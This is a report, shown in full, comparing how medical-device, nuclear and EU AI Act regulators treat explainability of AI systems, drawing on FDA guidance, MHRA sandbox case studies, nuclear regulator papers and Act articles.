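The fracture software could not qualify, however well its makers explained it, because it analyses images. An app that advises patients directly could not qualify either. A program that suggests a drug to a doctor based on the patient's records and published guidelines might qualify.

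FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. The agency recommends that developers meet the last condition by stating the software's purpose, intended users and inputs, and by summarising in plain language how the algorithm works and what evidence supports it. The clinician should also see the patient information behind the recommendation and be told if important data are missing. Much of this is general transparency about the software rather than explainability.

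The revision also relaxed FDA's approach to software that gives a single recommendation, which the agency's 2022 guidance had treated as a device. FDA no longer intends to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. FDA still regulates software for time-critical decisions, such as sepsis alarms.

The exemption rewards explainability without requiring it. For example, a company whose program recommends cancer drugs can start selling it without FDA review if the program shows the doctor the relevant test results and the guideline passage that supports the choice. If doctors cannot review the basis for the recommendations, the company has to seek authorisation, which takes time and money. Its submission can rely on evidence of performance, and the draft guidance does not ask for the explanation that would have earned the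 exemption.

The rationale for this exemption is plausible, since a doctor who can check the software's advice provides a safeguard that FDA would otherwise have to provide. But software can qualify by enabling a review, and a busy doctor may accept the recommendation without doing one. Trials are needed to determine whether explanations help clinicians catch errors. Exempt software also avoids FDA's scrutiny of its accuracy and its performance across subgroups, so a program that clearly explains poor recommendations could reach doctors more easily than an accurate black box.

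It is also unclear whether the "basis" has to be what actually produced the model's recommendation. A language model could recommend a drug because of a misleading phrase in the patient's notes, then cite a genuine guideline that supports the same drug. The doctor could check the guideline and reasonably accept the advice for this patient. But the citation would not show that the same phrase might produce a bad recommendation for the next patient.

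### Approving changes in advance

Device regulators are more flexible than EASA about models that change after approval. In a predetermined change control plan, as FDA describes it, the manufacturer specifies its intended changes, how it will make and test them, and their expected benefits and risks. If FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission, as long as it follows the plan.

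The plan for the fracture software might allow the manufacturer to retrain the model every six months on new X-rays. The manufacturer could release the new version only if recall on a fixed set of test images stayed above 90% and did not fall by more than two percentage points in any age group. Otherwise, the old version would stay in service. A change outside the plan, such as detecting tumours, would need a new submission.

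A plan like this relies on tests and doesn't require anyone to explain why the new weights work better than the old ones. But an update may make existing explanations outdated. Two versions can have the same recall and use different parts of the image, so a chart of the features that mattered to the first version may be wrong for the second. Investigators therefore need to know which version produced an output. FDA's identification rules help because a new version of a device needs a new unique identifier.

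The UK does not yet have an equivalent that works well for AI. MHRA held a workshop on change control plans and monitoring in February 2026, according to its *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report*. Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) reports that the agency has since promised draft guidance by December 2026 on managing changes.

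### The UK's AI Airlock

MHRA has studied explainability directly through the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox where it works through problems with developers before settling its policy. The first two phases involved 11 innovators and seven regulatory challenges, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock*. A third phase is open.

In March 2025 the Airlock brought together people from the health service, government, universities and industry to discuss what different audiences need. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* records that discussion and is not formal policy. Participants wanted explanations tailored to the audience, and warned that too much detail could reduce clinicians' confidence and too little could lead to blind trust. They favoured a short summary with more detail one click away, and suggested that MHRA develop criteria for each group of users and a standard template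 for written explanations.

The workshop also discussed BS/AAMI 34971, a standard on managing the risks of machine learning in devices, which comes closer to requiring explainability than the 2024 principles do. Under this standard, an explainable system presents the important factors behind a decision in a form people can understand and, where possible, the weight of each. Manufacturers can still use a system that is too opaque to explain fully, but they should justify this and add other safeguards. FDA's draft recommends a closely related American document.

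Participants were less confident about particular techniques. They noted that SHAP and LIME rely on models that themselves need explaining, and that the factors these methods pick out may not match clinical reasoning. One suggestion was to check whether several methods agree. That would expose some errors, but methods that test a model in similar ways can share the same fault.

The workshop report is inconsistent about the tradeoff with accuracy. It lists earlier MHRA work as finding that a necessary tradeoff between interpretability and accuracy is a "myth", but its summary acknowledges an "ongoing tension" between performance and explainability.

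MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report* describes a case study meant to examine that tension. It involved OncoFlow, a tool for the meetings in which hospital specialists decide on cancer treatment. One part of the tool extracts facts from medical reports, and another matches the patient to treatment guidelines. The developers expected simpler models to be easier to explain and large language models to perform better. They compared a rule-based system, a language model trained on clinical data and a hybrid of the two, using 9,000 tissue reports and 3,000 radiology reports from breast cancer patients at one London hospital trust. They used 80% of the data for training and split the rest between testing and validation.

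The rule-based system extracted dates and numbers but did poorly at connecting findings across reports written in different styles. The final language-model configuration reached up to 90% accuracy in extracting clinical facts, against a benchmark of 80%. For treatment matching, the developers used a language model to search the guidelines and quote the relevant passages. The best version retrieved the right guidelines 92% of the time and matched drug protocols with 100% accuracy. The tool still made up information in 3.4% of cases and tended to overgeneralise where the guidelines had gaps.

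These results show that the rule-based system was not good enough for this job, but they are weaker evidence about the tradeoff. The developers reported accuracy for each type of model but did not score explainability on a comparable scale, so readers can't tell how much of one they gave up for the other. The case study also reports that a "reasoning" feature, in which the model writes out its steps, made errors easier to trace. As with any chain-of-thought, those steps may omit what caused the answer. The quoted guideline passages are more dependable, because a doctor can check them against the patient's file regardless of how the model found them. In the US, they would also help a developer argue for the decision-support exemption.

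OncoFlow's developers also surveyed 16 clinicians. Twelve rated understanding the AI's reasoning as extremely important, and only one was comfortable accepting a recommendation without any explanation. Seven wanted a full breakdown of the inputs and the algorithm's logic, six preferred step-by-step reasoning, and three were satisfied with a brief summary. All 16 wanted to know about uncertainty. Most expected more detail when the risk to the patient was higher. MHRA takes this as support for tiers of explanation linked to a device's risk class.

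Sixteen people are too few to base a national requirement on, and the survey measured what clinicians want, which may differ from what helps them. In a second case study with the same problem, 19 trainee family doctors tested SmartGuideline, which answers clinical questions from published guidelines, and 83% found its answers moderately or strongly explainable. The MHRA acknowledges that this did not establish how much explainability clinicians need before they can trust a tool, and expects the amount to vary with their knowledge of medicine and of the patient.

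### What the National Commission recommended

The MHRA set up an independent National Commission in September 2025 to advise on regulating AI in healthcare. The Commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people and published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) accepted all of them on 6 October. This commits the government to act but does not change the law, so manufacturers must still follow the existing device regulations.

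The Commission focused mainly on evidence from devices in use. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) highlights continuous monitoring throughout a device's life, a searchable public source of safety information, stronger enforcement powers and staged authorisation for new models. It does not mention explainability, but it reports that patients want to know when AI plays a part in their care. The Commission recommended a proportionate approach to telling them, which would give them much less information than an explanation of why the AI produced a result.

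Some of the other recommendations could improve explanations indirectly. *MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare* (Robinson, 2026) quotes a recommendation that MHRA make AI devices identifiable after deployment, with version control, which would help investigators connect an output to the model that produced it. The Commission also wants MHRA to advise manufacturers on human factors in design and testing. England's health safety investigator, HSSIB, welcomed that advice in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (Taylor, 2026). HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* mentions user-centred design and transparency for the people who operate a device.

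The Commission also found a gap in the lowest risk class, Class I. HTN reports that many developers place their own software in this class, and that regulators have a limited understanding of the software's risks and benefits. MHRA plans to consult on classification in 2027. Until the classification rules change, better explanation rules for independently assessed devices would not apply to software that its developer has classified as low risk.

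Public opinion gives some support to the Commission's priorities. The Health Foundation, a charity that supplied research to the Commission, found in workshops with 78 people in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York that accuracy was their top priority. Participants also considered human oversight critical. This is a reason not to dismiss explanation altogether, since a doctor who oversees an AI system needs some way to recognise a bad output.

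Monitoring can help with this. Another Airlock project tested a dashboard that tracks the quality of the data going into an AI system, changes in its outputs, and how often clinicians agree with it. The MHRA report on the pilot notes that clinicians tend to agree with AI without thinking (automation bias), so high agreement could mean either that the AI is right or that nobody is checking it. Comparing a sample of outputs with later test results or independent readings would show which is the case.

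### Generative AI

Generative AI makes all of these methods harder to apply. The fracture software has a limited range of outputs, so a manufacturer can measure how often each is right. A medical chatbot can produce an unlimited number of answers and may give different answers to the same question.

In the SmartGuideline case study, the developers tried to measure this variation by generating ten answers to each question and comparing them. The wording varied a lot, but two automated measures of similarity in meaning gave 94% and 97%. These figures are encouraging for a tool that should give consistent advice, but similarity scores can miss small differences that matter in medicine, such as the difference between "5 mg" and "50 mg", and ten consistent answers can all be wrong. The developers also found that techniques that reduced invented information made the tool leave out more.

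In the US, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices on 18 August (FDA, 2026), asking for comments on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The agency intends to draft guidance during fiscal year 2027, so it has no specific requirements for these devices yet. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* describes the proposal as "competency-based". The term suggests something like an exam for doctors, in which examiners use a candidate's answers to a sample of questions to infer how well the candidate will handle others.

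Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question FDA's authority over devices that could perform a doctor's duties. The comparison with doctors also has a technical weakness. Examiners can assume that a doctor who handles difficult cases well will also handle easy ones, but an odd phrase in an easy question may cause a language model to fail it. The test would therefore need many variations of ordinary questions as well as hard ones.

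The UK plans to combine testing before release with supervised use. Under the Commission's staged authorisation, a hospital would first use a new model under close supervision and tight limits, and the developer would earn fuller authorisation by showing that the model performs safely. The MHRA compares this to British learner drivers' L-plates. Neil Lawrence, who chaired the Commission's technology group, argued that regulators cannot rely on a single approval because generative AI can behave differently across circumstances and change after deployment. He also wants developers to be honest about uncertainty, so that patients and clinicians know when to question an answer.

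Supervised use can add a lot of evidence about safety, by the same statistics that limit testing in aviation. If a chatbot gives no dangerous answers in 300 independent test conversations, the 95% upper limit on its true rate of dangerous answers is still about 1%. After 30,000 supervised conversations without a dangerous answer, the limit falls to about 0.01%, or one in 10,000. The lower limit applies to later patients only if they resemble the supervised ones, the model stays the same, and the supervisors notice every dangerous answer. For that, supervisors need enough information to judge each answer for themselves, such as the patient's data and the guideline passages that should support the advice.

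## What do nuclear regulators require?

Nuclear regulators require a plant's operator to demonstrate that the plant is safe, and that demonstration must cover any AI the operator uses. Their main publications on AI contain no binding requirement that it be explainable. They focus on whether the plant would stay safe if the AI went wrong. An operator may therefore be able to use a model that nobody can explain, as long as simpler equipment limits the harm it can do.

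### The three-regulator paper

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set out their shared thinking in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). They say in a disclaimer that the paper does not represent "either requirements or guidance". If one of the three accepts an AI system, the others need not accept a similar one.

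Operators therefore have to work from existing rules and standards, which weren't written for AI. For example, no standard covers an AI tool that helps staff in a reactor's control room make decisions, but there are standards for control rooms, for safety software and for classifying equipment by its importance. The regulators would expect an operator who wanted such a tool to apply the closest standards, find where they don't fit the AI, and add safeguards to cover the gaps. They thought nuclear standards specific to AI were unlikely to be available in the near future.

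The paper sorts AI systems into four regions by how serious a failure would be and how much the AI does without human involvement.

| Region | Effect of a failure on safety or security | Autonomy | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or none | AI informs or assists people | The operator may have more flexibility |
| 2 | Little or none | AI acts, with little or no supervision | People have less time to step in, so the operator must keep the model up to date |
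| 3 | Potentially significant | AI informs or assists people | People can check the output before using it, and need a robust way to do so. An example is a tool that helps to design a safety system |
| 4 | Potentially significant | AI acts, with little or no supervision | People may not have time to check the output, so either the AI must work or sturdier equipment must make up for its failure. An example is an AI-optimised protection algorithm |

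Regions 3 and 4 differ mainly in how much time people have to check the AI's output. An explanation could help an engineer in region 3 who has a week to review a proposed design. In region 4, where the AI is most dangerous, it would do little for an operator who may have no time to read it, although certifiers and investigators could still use it.

A low rating can also be misleading. The regulators describe an AI system that analyses maintenance data for a plant's turbine and recommends skipping some of the work. The turbine is not a safety system, but less maintenance could make it shut down unexpectedly more often. Each shutdown can force the reactor to shut down too, which relies on the reactor's protection system. To put illustrative numbers on this,

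unprotected shutdowns per year = shutdowns per year × chance that protection fails

If protection fails once in 10,000 demands and there is one shutdown a year, the risk that protection fails when needed is 1 in 10,000 per year. If the AI's advice raises the number of shutdowns to three a year, that risk triples, even though the AI has no connection to the protection system. A faithful explanation of each recommendation, such as "vibration in this bearing is low", would not reveal the problem, so someone has to analyse how the turbine affects the reactor.

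### A simple system does not need an explainable model

Nuclear engineering standards call for technology that is as simple as possible, so that engineers can analyse how it might fail and few failure modes remain unknown. The regulators conclude that operators should sometimes not use AI at all, because it would complicate a straightforward system. In other cases, they conclude that operators should pair the AI with the simplest possible technology, to stop an unknown failure in the AI from causing harm.

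This principle applies to the whole system, whereas explainability concerns why the AI produces its outputs. A system can have either property without the other. The earlier two-term formula for a pump alarm is easy to read, but if it takes readings from a wireless network and automatically reschedules maintenance across a plant, the system around it could fail in dozens of ways. Conversely, a neural network may be impossible to follow and still be part of a system that is easy to analyse.

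The regulators suggest that constraining an AI's output may let people trust the wider system rather than the AI. Suppose a neural network adjusts a valve to improve a plant's efficiency, but its commands pass through a conventional controller. The controller accepts only positions between 40% and 60% open, and moves the valve by at most two percentage points a minute. If engineers have shown that every movement within those limits is safe, they don't need to know why the network's output was 52%.

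This works well only if the safe limits are simple. If a position of 58% is safe at full power but not at half power, the controller must also take the reactor's power into account, which makes it more complicated. Limits on single movements may also not prevent harmful sequences. A network that keeps moving the valve back and forth between 45% and 55% could wear it out without ever breaking a limit on position or speed. And tighter limits leave less room for the efficiency gains that were the reason for using AI.

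The regulators depend on such limits because, they write, no method exists to quantify an AI component's probability of failure within a system, and testing alone cannot give significant assurance for most AI systems. The statistical problem with testing described for aviation applies here too, since the events that matter most in a reactor are rare.

They also write that it is not currently feasible to interpret transparently how an AI system's output relates to its inputs. That is too sweeping, because their definition of AI covers technologies that learn from data, which would include a short decision tree that anyone can read. The claim is much more reasonable for large neural networks.

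The regulators recommend monitoring an AI system as well as constraining its outputs. Software can check for falling accuracy or for plant data that no longer resembles the training data. The constraints make this easier because they leave less to monitor.

They also suggest dividing the AI into modules with separate jobs, partly to make it more explainable. For example, one module could read a gauge from a camera image and another could decide whether the reading is abnormal. If the system raises a false alarm, an investigator can see whether the first module misread the gauge or the second misjudged the reading, though not why the module made the error. Developers may want to reuse modules, but the regulators warn that a camera system trained to spot fires in an auxiliary building may not work as well in a room full of safety equipment.

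Control-room staff would notice the loss of explainability directly. Reactor operators can memorise the logic of their circuits and can usually tell when an instrument is wrong by comparing it with others, but they can't do this with a black box. The regulators expect some operators to second-guess the AI and others to come to trust it completely and stop checking. They suggest remedies including training, conventional software as a guardrail, displays of uncertainty and alarms for questionable performance. Most of these show the operator when to doubt the AI, but don't explain why it gave a particular answer.

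### The UK's two-part justification

In the UK, an operator justifies a computer-based safety system in two parts. The first, production excellence, shows that the developers worked well at every stage from specification to commissioning. In the second, independent confidence-building measures, other people thoroughly examine whether the system is fit for purpose. The two parts support each other, since a careful process can still produce a bad system and an examination can miss faults.

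In a report for ONR, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), the safety consultancy Adelard finds that AI systems should follow the same two-part approach, but that AI makes both parts much harder. The report advises the regulator and does not set requirements.

**Production excellence** normally means following accepted standards and good practice, which help developers find and remove faults at each stage of development. Adelard points out that good practice for AI is still unsettled and may quickly become outdated. Even a perfect standard would help less with a trained model than with conventional software, because engineers cannot trace the model's behaviour back to a specification.

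The specification is often incomplete. A requirement such as "identify people in the image" doesn't specify how to treat a reflection, a poster or a boot sticking out from behind a pipe. In effect, the training examples determine how the system treats these cases, which may not be what the designer intended. Adelard argues that this is hard to avoid, because if developers could write down the right answer for every input, they could probably build the system without AI.

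Faults are also harder to correct in a neural network than in conventional code. A programmer who finds a wrong threshold in conventional code can change that line and test the parts that depend on it. If a neural network misses a person in a dark corner, its developers have to change the data or the model and train it again. Retraining may change how the network handles every other image and introduce new errors, so they have to repeat all the tests.

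**Independent examination** is weaker too. Existing tools can analyse the code that runs the model and show, for example, that it will not crash. But examiners can learn little from the code about what the model has learned, so they can often only test the model as a black box.

Such tests reveal less about AI models than about ordinary software. Suppose a conventional alarm sounds when vibration exceeds 0.8. An examiner can see that this is the only threshold in the code, so successful tests at 0.79 and 0.81 give good reason to expect the right result at 0.85. A neural network might pass at 0.79, 0.81 and 0.90 but fail at 0.85. Adelard describes the outputs of AI models as often "poorly behaved" in this sense, so examiners can't assume that a model will respond correctly to inputs between two successful tests. When the inputs are images or video, examiners can't test them all either.

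Adelard concludes that an AI component can't currently achieve the same reliability as conventional software. It calls the problems of specification and testing "effectively insurmountable" for all but the simplest applications, and makes a similar exception for the simplest models when it discusses predicting the effects of a change. These exceptions support using inherently interpretable models where they are good enough. An examiner can read every branch of a short decision tree and work out its behaviour between the test points, which restores much of the second part of the justification. The first part would still have a gap, because a readable model isn't necessarily traceable.

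### When AI may be acceptable anyway

Lower reliability does not rule AI out. UK operators have to show that risks are tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, so they can compare the risk that AI adds with the risk that it removes. The three regulators give the example of a glove box, a sealed container in which people handle hazardous material through built-in gloves. An AI-controlled system doing this work might occasionally damage the container, but if that risk is negligible, the reduction in workers' radiation doses could justify using the system. The operator could make this argument without explaining the AI's individual movements, but would need good evidence about the consequences of a wrong movement.

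Adelard therefore expects operators to justify the whole system, including the people and the conventional equipment around the AI. They need to show that they have identified all the hazards, that the system deals with them, and that the remaining risk is acceptable. An opaque model makes it hard to show that the list of hazards is complete, but better explanations could help. For example, if a feature attribution shows that a model relies heavily on one temperature sensor, engineers know to study what happens when that sensor fails.

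The operator must also show that someone or something will detect failures, and explanations help less with this requirement. If the AI's job is to flag "unusual" readings and nobody has defined "unusual", it may be unclear whether a particular flag is a failure, even with a full account of how the model produced it. The developer has to define the task more precisely, or the operator has to make sure that neither a false flag nor a missed one can do much harm.

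Adelard distinguishes four roles for AI: providing information, giving advice, exercising limited control and acting with full autonomy. People can often check information against another source. If a tool displays a pump's temperature, for example, an operator can look at another thermometer. Advice is harder to assess because people may need to understand the reasons for it, so explainability matters more. If the tool recommends shutting the pump down next week, the operator needs to know what failure it predicts. Adelard recommends that researchers develop assurance methods for systems up to limited control before they attempt full autonomy.

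The report also calls for interfaces that let operators question the AI's reasoning, data and results. It warns that organisations often put a person in charge of an AI system to take the blame when it fails, without giving that person a realistic chance of spotting the failure. Explaining the outputs would not fix this if the operator had no time to read the explanations or no safe way to intervene.

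### What the first RegLab cycle concluded

An international project called RegLab has since considered explainability for AI that looks for anomalies in live plant data. In RegLab, regulators, plant operators and technology developers work through a hypothetical application together. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* summarises the first cycle, which dealt with this use. Regulators or technical organisations from Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, Spain, the UK and the US supported the project.

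Participants in an OECD NEA project concluded that explainable AI is essential for supporting a safety justification, but is not enough on its own where a failure could have serious consequences, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026). For those uses, they wanted to keep defence in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection. They reached these conclusions after developing a mock case for an AI system's safety, security, safeguards and environmental protection and examining it over two workshops.

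The participants discussed whether AI could justify running a plant closer to its operating limits. An explanation might help engineers understand why the AI rates this as safe, but the model can be wrong even if the explanation describes it accurately. The participants suggested checking the AI's output against fixed rules or a physics model, or using AI only to supplement conventional analysis. For example, if the AI classifies a strange temperature reading as a sensor fault, engineers could use a physics model to check whether the coolant's flow and temperature still match the reactor's power.

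These layers protect the plant only if they are reasonably independent. Suppose an AI monitor misses one dangerous event in ten and a conventional system misses one in 1,000. If their failures are unrelated, both miss

1/10 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000

of dangerous events. But if both use the same sensor, and that sensor is broken in one event out of 2,000, they will jointly miss at least one in 2,000. That is five times as many. Adelard's report gives a reason to worry about this, since AI is more likely to behave unexpectedly when other components have failed, because its training data contains few examples. An operator who can't justify the one-in-ten figure should leave it out of the calculation and show that the conventional system is good enough alone.

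The Nuclear Energy Agency says that AI systems must be able to "show their working" with justifications that people can quantify and audit. Like the US exemption for clinical software, the agency's wording does not specify whether the justification must reflect how the model actually produced its output.

The participants also wanted representative, traceable and independently checked data, and tight boundaries to keep the AI within the conditions it was trained on. They recommended that working groups develop good practice on verification, residual risks and the practical limits of AI. RegLab's conclusion about explainability rests on expert judgement, not on a test of a working AI system in a plant. It still carries some weight because the participants included people who would have to approve, operate or build such a system.

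### The US regulator's position

The NRC now publishes its AI plans under the heading "Super Intelligence". An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". NRC's *Super Intelligence* says that both terms refer to the same technologies unless it indicates otherwise, so an "SI-enabled" monitoring system may be ordinary machine learning, even though "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* notes that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that not all agencies have switched, so anyone looking for federal rules needs to search for both terms.

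Since the renaming, NRC still considers its existing framework "generally sufficient" for AI, and thinks clarification or guidance may help in some areas. It bases this view on an assessment it began in June 2023 and published in October 2024. The Southwest Research Institute carried out the assessment, examining NRC's regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, and found potential gaps in 71 of the guides.

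The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International describes the eight categories of gap. Many concern guides that assume a person will do a job, such as testing equipment or monitoring radiation. Others concern calculations made with AI, tests before a plant starts up, safety software and the training of operators. For example, if an AI system takes over a task, it is unclear whether operators should still train to do it or need a switch to take back control.

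Explainability is not one of the eight categories, nor is it among the four subjects on which the institute recommended new guidance. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) lists those subjects as data quality, rare events, fail-safe design, and the testing and documentation of computations. Explainability may be missing partly because the institute looked for conflicts with existing text, and there was no reason for older guides to mention explanations of machine learning.

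Two NRC rules restrict the kind of model an operator can use. According to Nuclear Engineering International, they call for physics-based models of emergency core cooling and of fracture toughness, a material's resistance to cracking. NRC's other regulations generally leave the method of calculation open. The two rules come closer to a binding explainability requirement than anything in the AI papers, because engineers can relate a physics model's equations to known processes. However, they don't require an explanation of each result. A large physics simulation can meet them even if it is hard to follow in practice, while an easily followed decision tree learned from data would not.

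Matt Dennis, a senior data scientist at the NRC, has acknowledged that explainability is difficult to fit into this framework. He described federal regulations as fairly flexible but said that it gets "a little more nuanced" when someone has to verify a system's explainability and interpretability against regulatory standards (Nextgov, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI*, 2025).

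An NRC working group has considered how to fill the gaps. According to Dennis's September 2025 slides, the group preferred internal staff guides, technical reports or a general regulatory guide on AI. Its least preferred options included writing new rules, relying on industry standards and doing nothing. The group recommended starting with particular uses, such as online monitoring, and choosing a suitable form of guidance for each. Dennis also noted that without guidance, applicants and reviewers find it hard to judge whether an application is complete.

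Since then, progress has been slow to reach applicants. In June 2023, Nuclear News' *NRC issues strategic plan for reviewing AI in nuclear applications* reported that NRC expected licence applications involving AI within a few years. The *FY26 AI Strategic Plan*, from September 2025, focuses largely on how NRC's own staff can use AI. In November 2026, NRC still described changes to its guidance as "potential".

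### A trial review

A mock application gives the best indication of what NRC might ask about explainability. *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes the exercise, carried out by NRC and two national laboratories, Argonne and Sandia. Argonne supplied a system that looks for faults in equipment for purifying liquid sodium, which some advanced reactors use as a coolant, and Sandia developed a way to evaluate it.

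The system contains a physics model of the equipment, which engineers calibrate with data from normal running. When sensor readings depart from the model's predictions, a second program works out which faults would best account for the difference. It starts with a prior probability for each fault and updates it:

updated probability = prior × chance of this reading if the fault is present ÷ total for all possibilities

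Suppose a temperature reading is too high. Before seeing it, the engineers put the chance of a broken sensor at 4%, of a fault in the cold trap (which removes impurities from the sodium) at 1%, and of no fault at 95%. Such a reading would occur in 50% of cases with a broken sensor, 90% with a faulty trap and 1% with no fault. Multiplying each initial probability by the matching rate gives 0.02, 0.009 and 0.0095, which add up to 0.0385. The updated probability of a broken sensor is 0.02 ÷ 0.0385, or 52%, and that of a faulty trap is 23%.

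Anyone can follow this reasoning, but the answer depends heavily on the prior probabilities, which still need evidence to support them. If the engineers had put the chance of a trap fault at 3% and of no fault at 93%, the probability would be 48% for a trap fault and 36% for a sensor fault, and the maintenance crew would look in a different place first. The reviewers in the exercise asked how the applicant had set the priors, how accuracy varies with each input, what happens when a faulty sensor is removed, and how the applicant would choose the threshold for detecting a fault.

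Sandia's evaluation covers performance, bias and robustness, transparency, safety and security risks, and usability. It grades transparency on four levels, from a black box to a system that people can form an accurate mental model of. This is closer to what other regulators call explainability. Vilim and colleagues suggest using the grades as a checklist for deciding whether an application is ready for review, so a low grade could lead to more questions before the review starts. They do not propose a minimum grade for approval.

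The exercise was a fairly easy test of explainability because Argonne's system uses a physics model and explicit probabilities. A test with a large neural network would have shown more clearly what reviewers do when an applicant can't explain how a system reaches its conclusions. The NRC presented a draft of the full report in March 2026, according to its *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*.

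Vilim and colleagues also warn that the best-performing model may not produce the safest system, and propose that future work derive the accuracy an AI needs from its effect on the system's safety. For the sodium equipment, this would mean determining how long a trap fault can go unnoticed before it causes damage, and how often false alarms would lead the crew to ignore a real one. If a simpler model is accurate enough by both measures, the extra accuracy of a neural network might add little to the plant's safety.

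## What do the EU AI Act and banking and vehicle regulators require?

The EU's AI Act is binding law, unlike most of what aviation, device and nuclear regulators have published about explainability. It requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that users can interpret the outputs, and it gives some people a right to an explanation, though that right doesn't cover power supply and rarely covers aircraft or medical devices. US banking regulators require lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons, however complex the model is. Vehicle regulators focus instead on safety, and the maker of a driverless car mainly has to show that the car is safe.

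### The duties for high-risk systems

The Act places most duties on the provider, which is usually the company that develops the system. The deployer is the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital.

**Article 13** requires a system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The maker of the fracture software would have to tell hospitals what a score of 0.8 means, but if the software can't explain its scores, the requirement to describe that ability may not apply.

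The article doesn't define "interpret". A radiologist who knows that 80% of scans with a given score show a fracture can interpret the score in one sense, without knowing why a particular scan received it. If the article also required knowing why, it would exclude many large neural networks. The Act contains no such ban, so it seems more likely that the article requires only the first kind of interpretation.

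**Article 14** requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The article doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers should catch.

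**Article 12** requires the system to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor its operation. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. If an investigation starts a year after an accident, the logs may therefore be gone. The article specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. For other systems, a log could meet the general duty and still lack data needed to reconstruct an output.

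Under the EU AI Act, certifiers receive more information than deployers do. Annex IV requires technical documentation that includes the system's general logic and the reasons for key design choices. This is close to EASA's development explainability, although a provider can explain why it chose a neural network without being able to explain what the network learned.

### The right to an explanation

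Article 86 of the AI Act gives a person affected by some AI-based decisions the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer. Under the text as amended in July 2026, reproduced in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the deployer must have based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

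A bank could explain that a credit model scored the applicant, that a loan officer reviewed the score, and that existing debts were the main reason for refusal. This describes the decision but may leave out much of how the model worked. If the model relied on the applicant's postcode but the officer cited the debts, the explanation could describe the officer's reasoning accurately without mentioning the postcode's effect on the score.

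The right does not apply to critical infrastructure, which is point 2 of Annex III, so someone injured after an AI system cut off the electricity could not use Article 86 to find out why. The exception may exist because grid operators do not normally make decisions about individuals, and because a detailed explanation might help an attacker. The right also does not cover most medical devices, because they are high-risk under Annex I rather than Annex III. But Annex III does list emergency patient triage, so a patient whom an AI system ranked as less urgent might qualify.

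AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 of the AI Act matters only where the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not already give the affected person a right to an explanation. The GDPR right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, so Article 86 is most useful when a human made the decision with help from an AI system.

The GDPR right can be more demanding. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The EU's Court of Justice held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, but a counterfactual explanation, which shows how different data would have changed the result, might be. The words "actually applied" bring the ruling closer than Article 86 to requiring faithfulness.

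### How the Act reaches each sector

The table shows how the Act applies after the Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026.

| Sector | Route into the Act | Do Articles 12 to 14 apply directly? | Article 86 right? | Date for high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Annex I, Section A | Yes, if an independent body must assess the device | Not through this route | 2 August 2028 |
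| Aviation | Annex I, Section B, and Article 108 | No, but new aviation rules must take them into account | No | Set by aviation rules |
| Road vehicles | Annex I, Section B | No, but new vehicle rules must take them into account | No | Set by vehicle rules |
| Power supply | Annex III, point 2 | Yes, for safety components | No | 2 December 2027 |
| Credit scoring of individuals | Annex III, point 5 | Yes | Yes | 2 December 2027 |

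**Medical devices.** Annex I lists EU product laws in two sections. The Act applies alongside the laws in Section A, which include device law, so the maker of the fracture software would have to comply with both. Software in the lowest-risk device class, which its maker can assess alone, is generally not high-risk under this route.

The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B but left medical devices in Section A, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. The European Commission had proposed in December 2025 moving devices too, as part of a separate revision of device law. Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* gives the new deadline for device makers as 2 August 2028, a year later than before.

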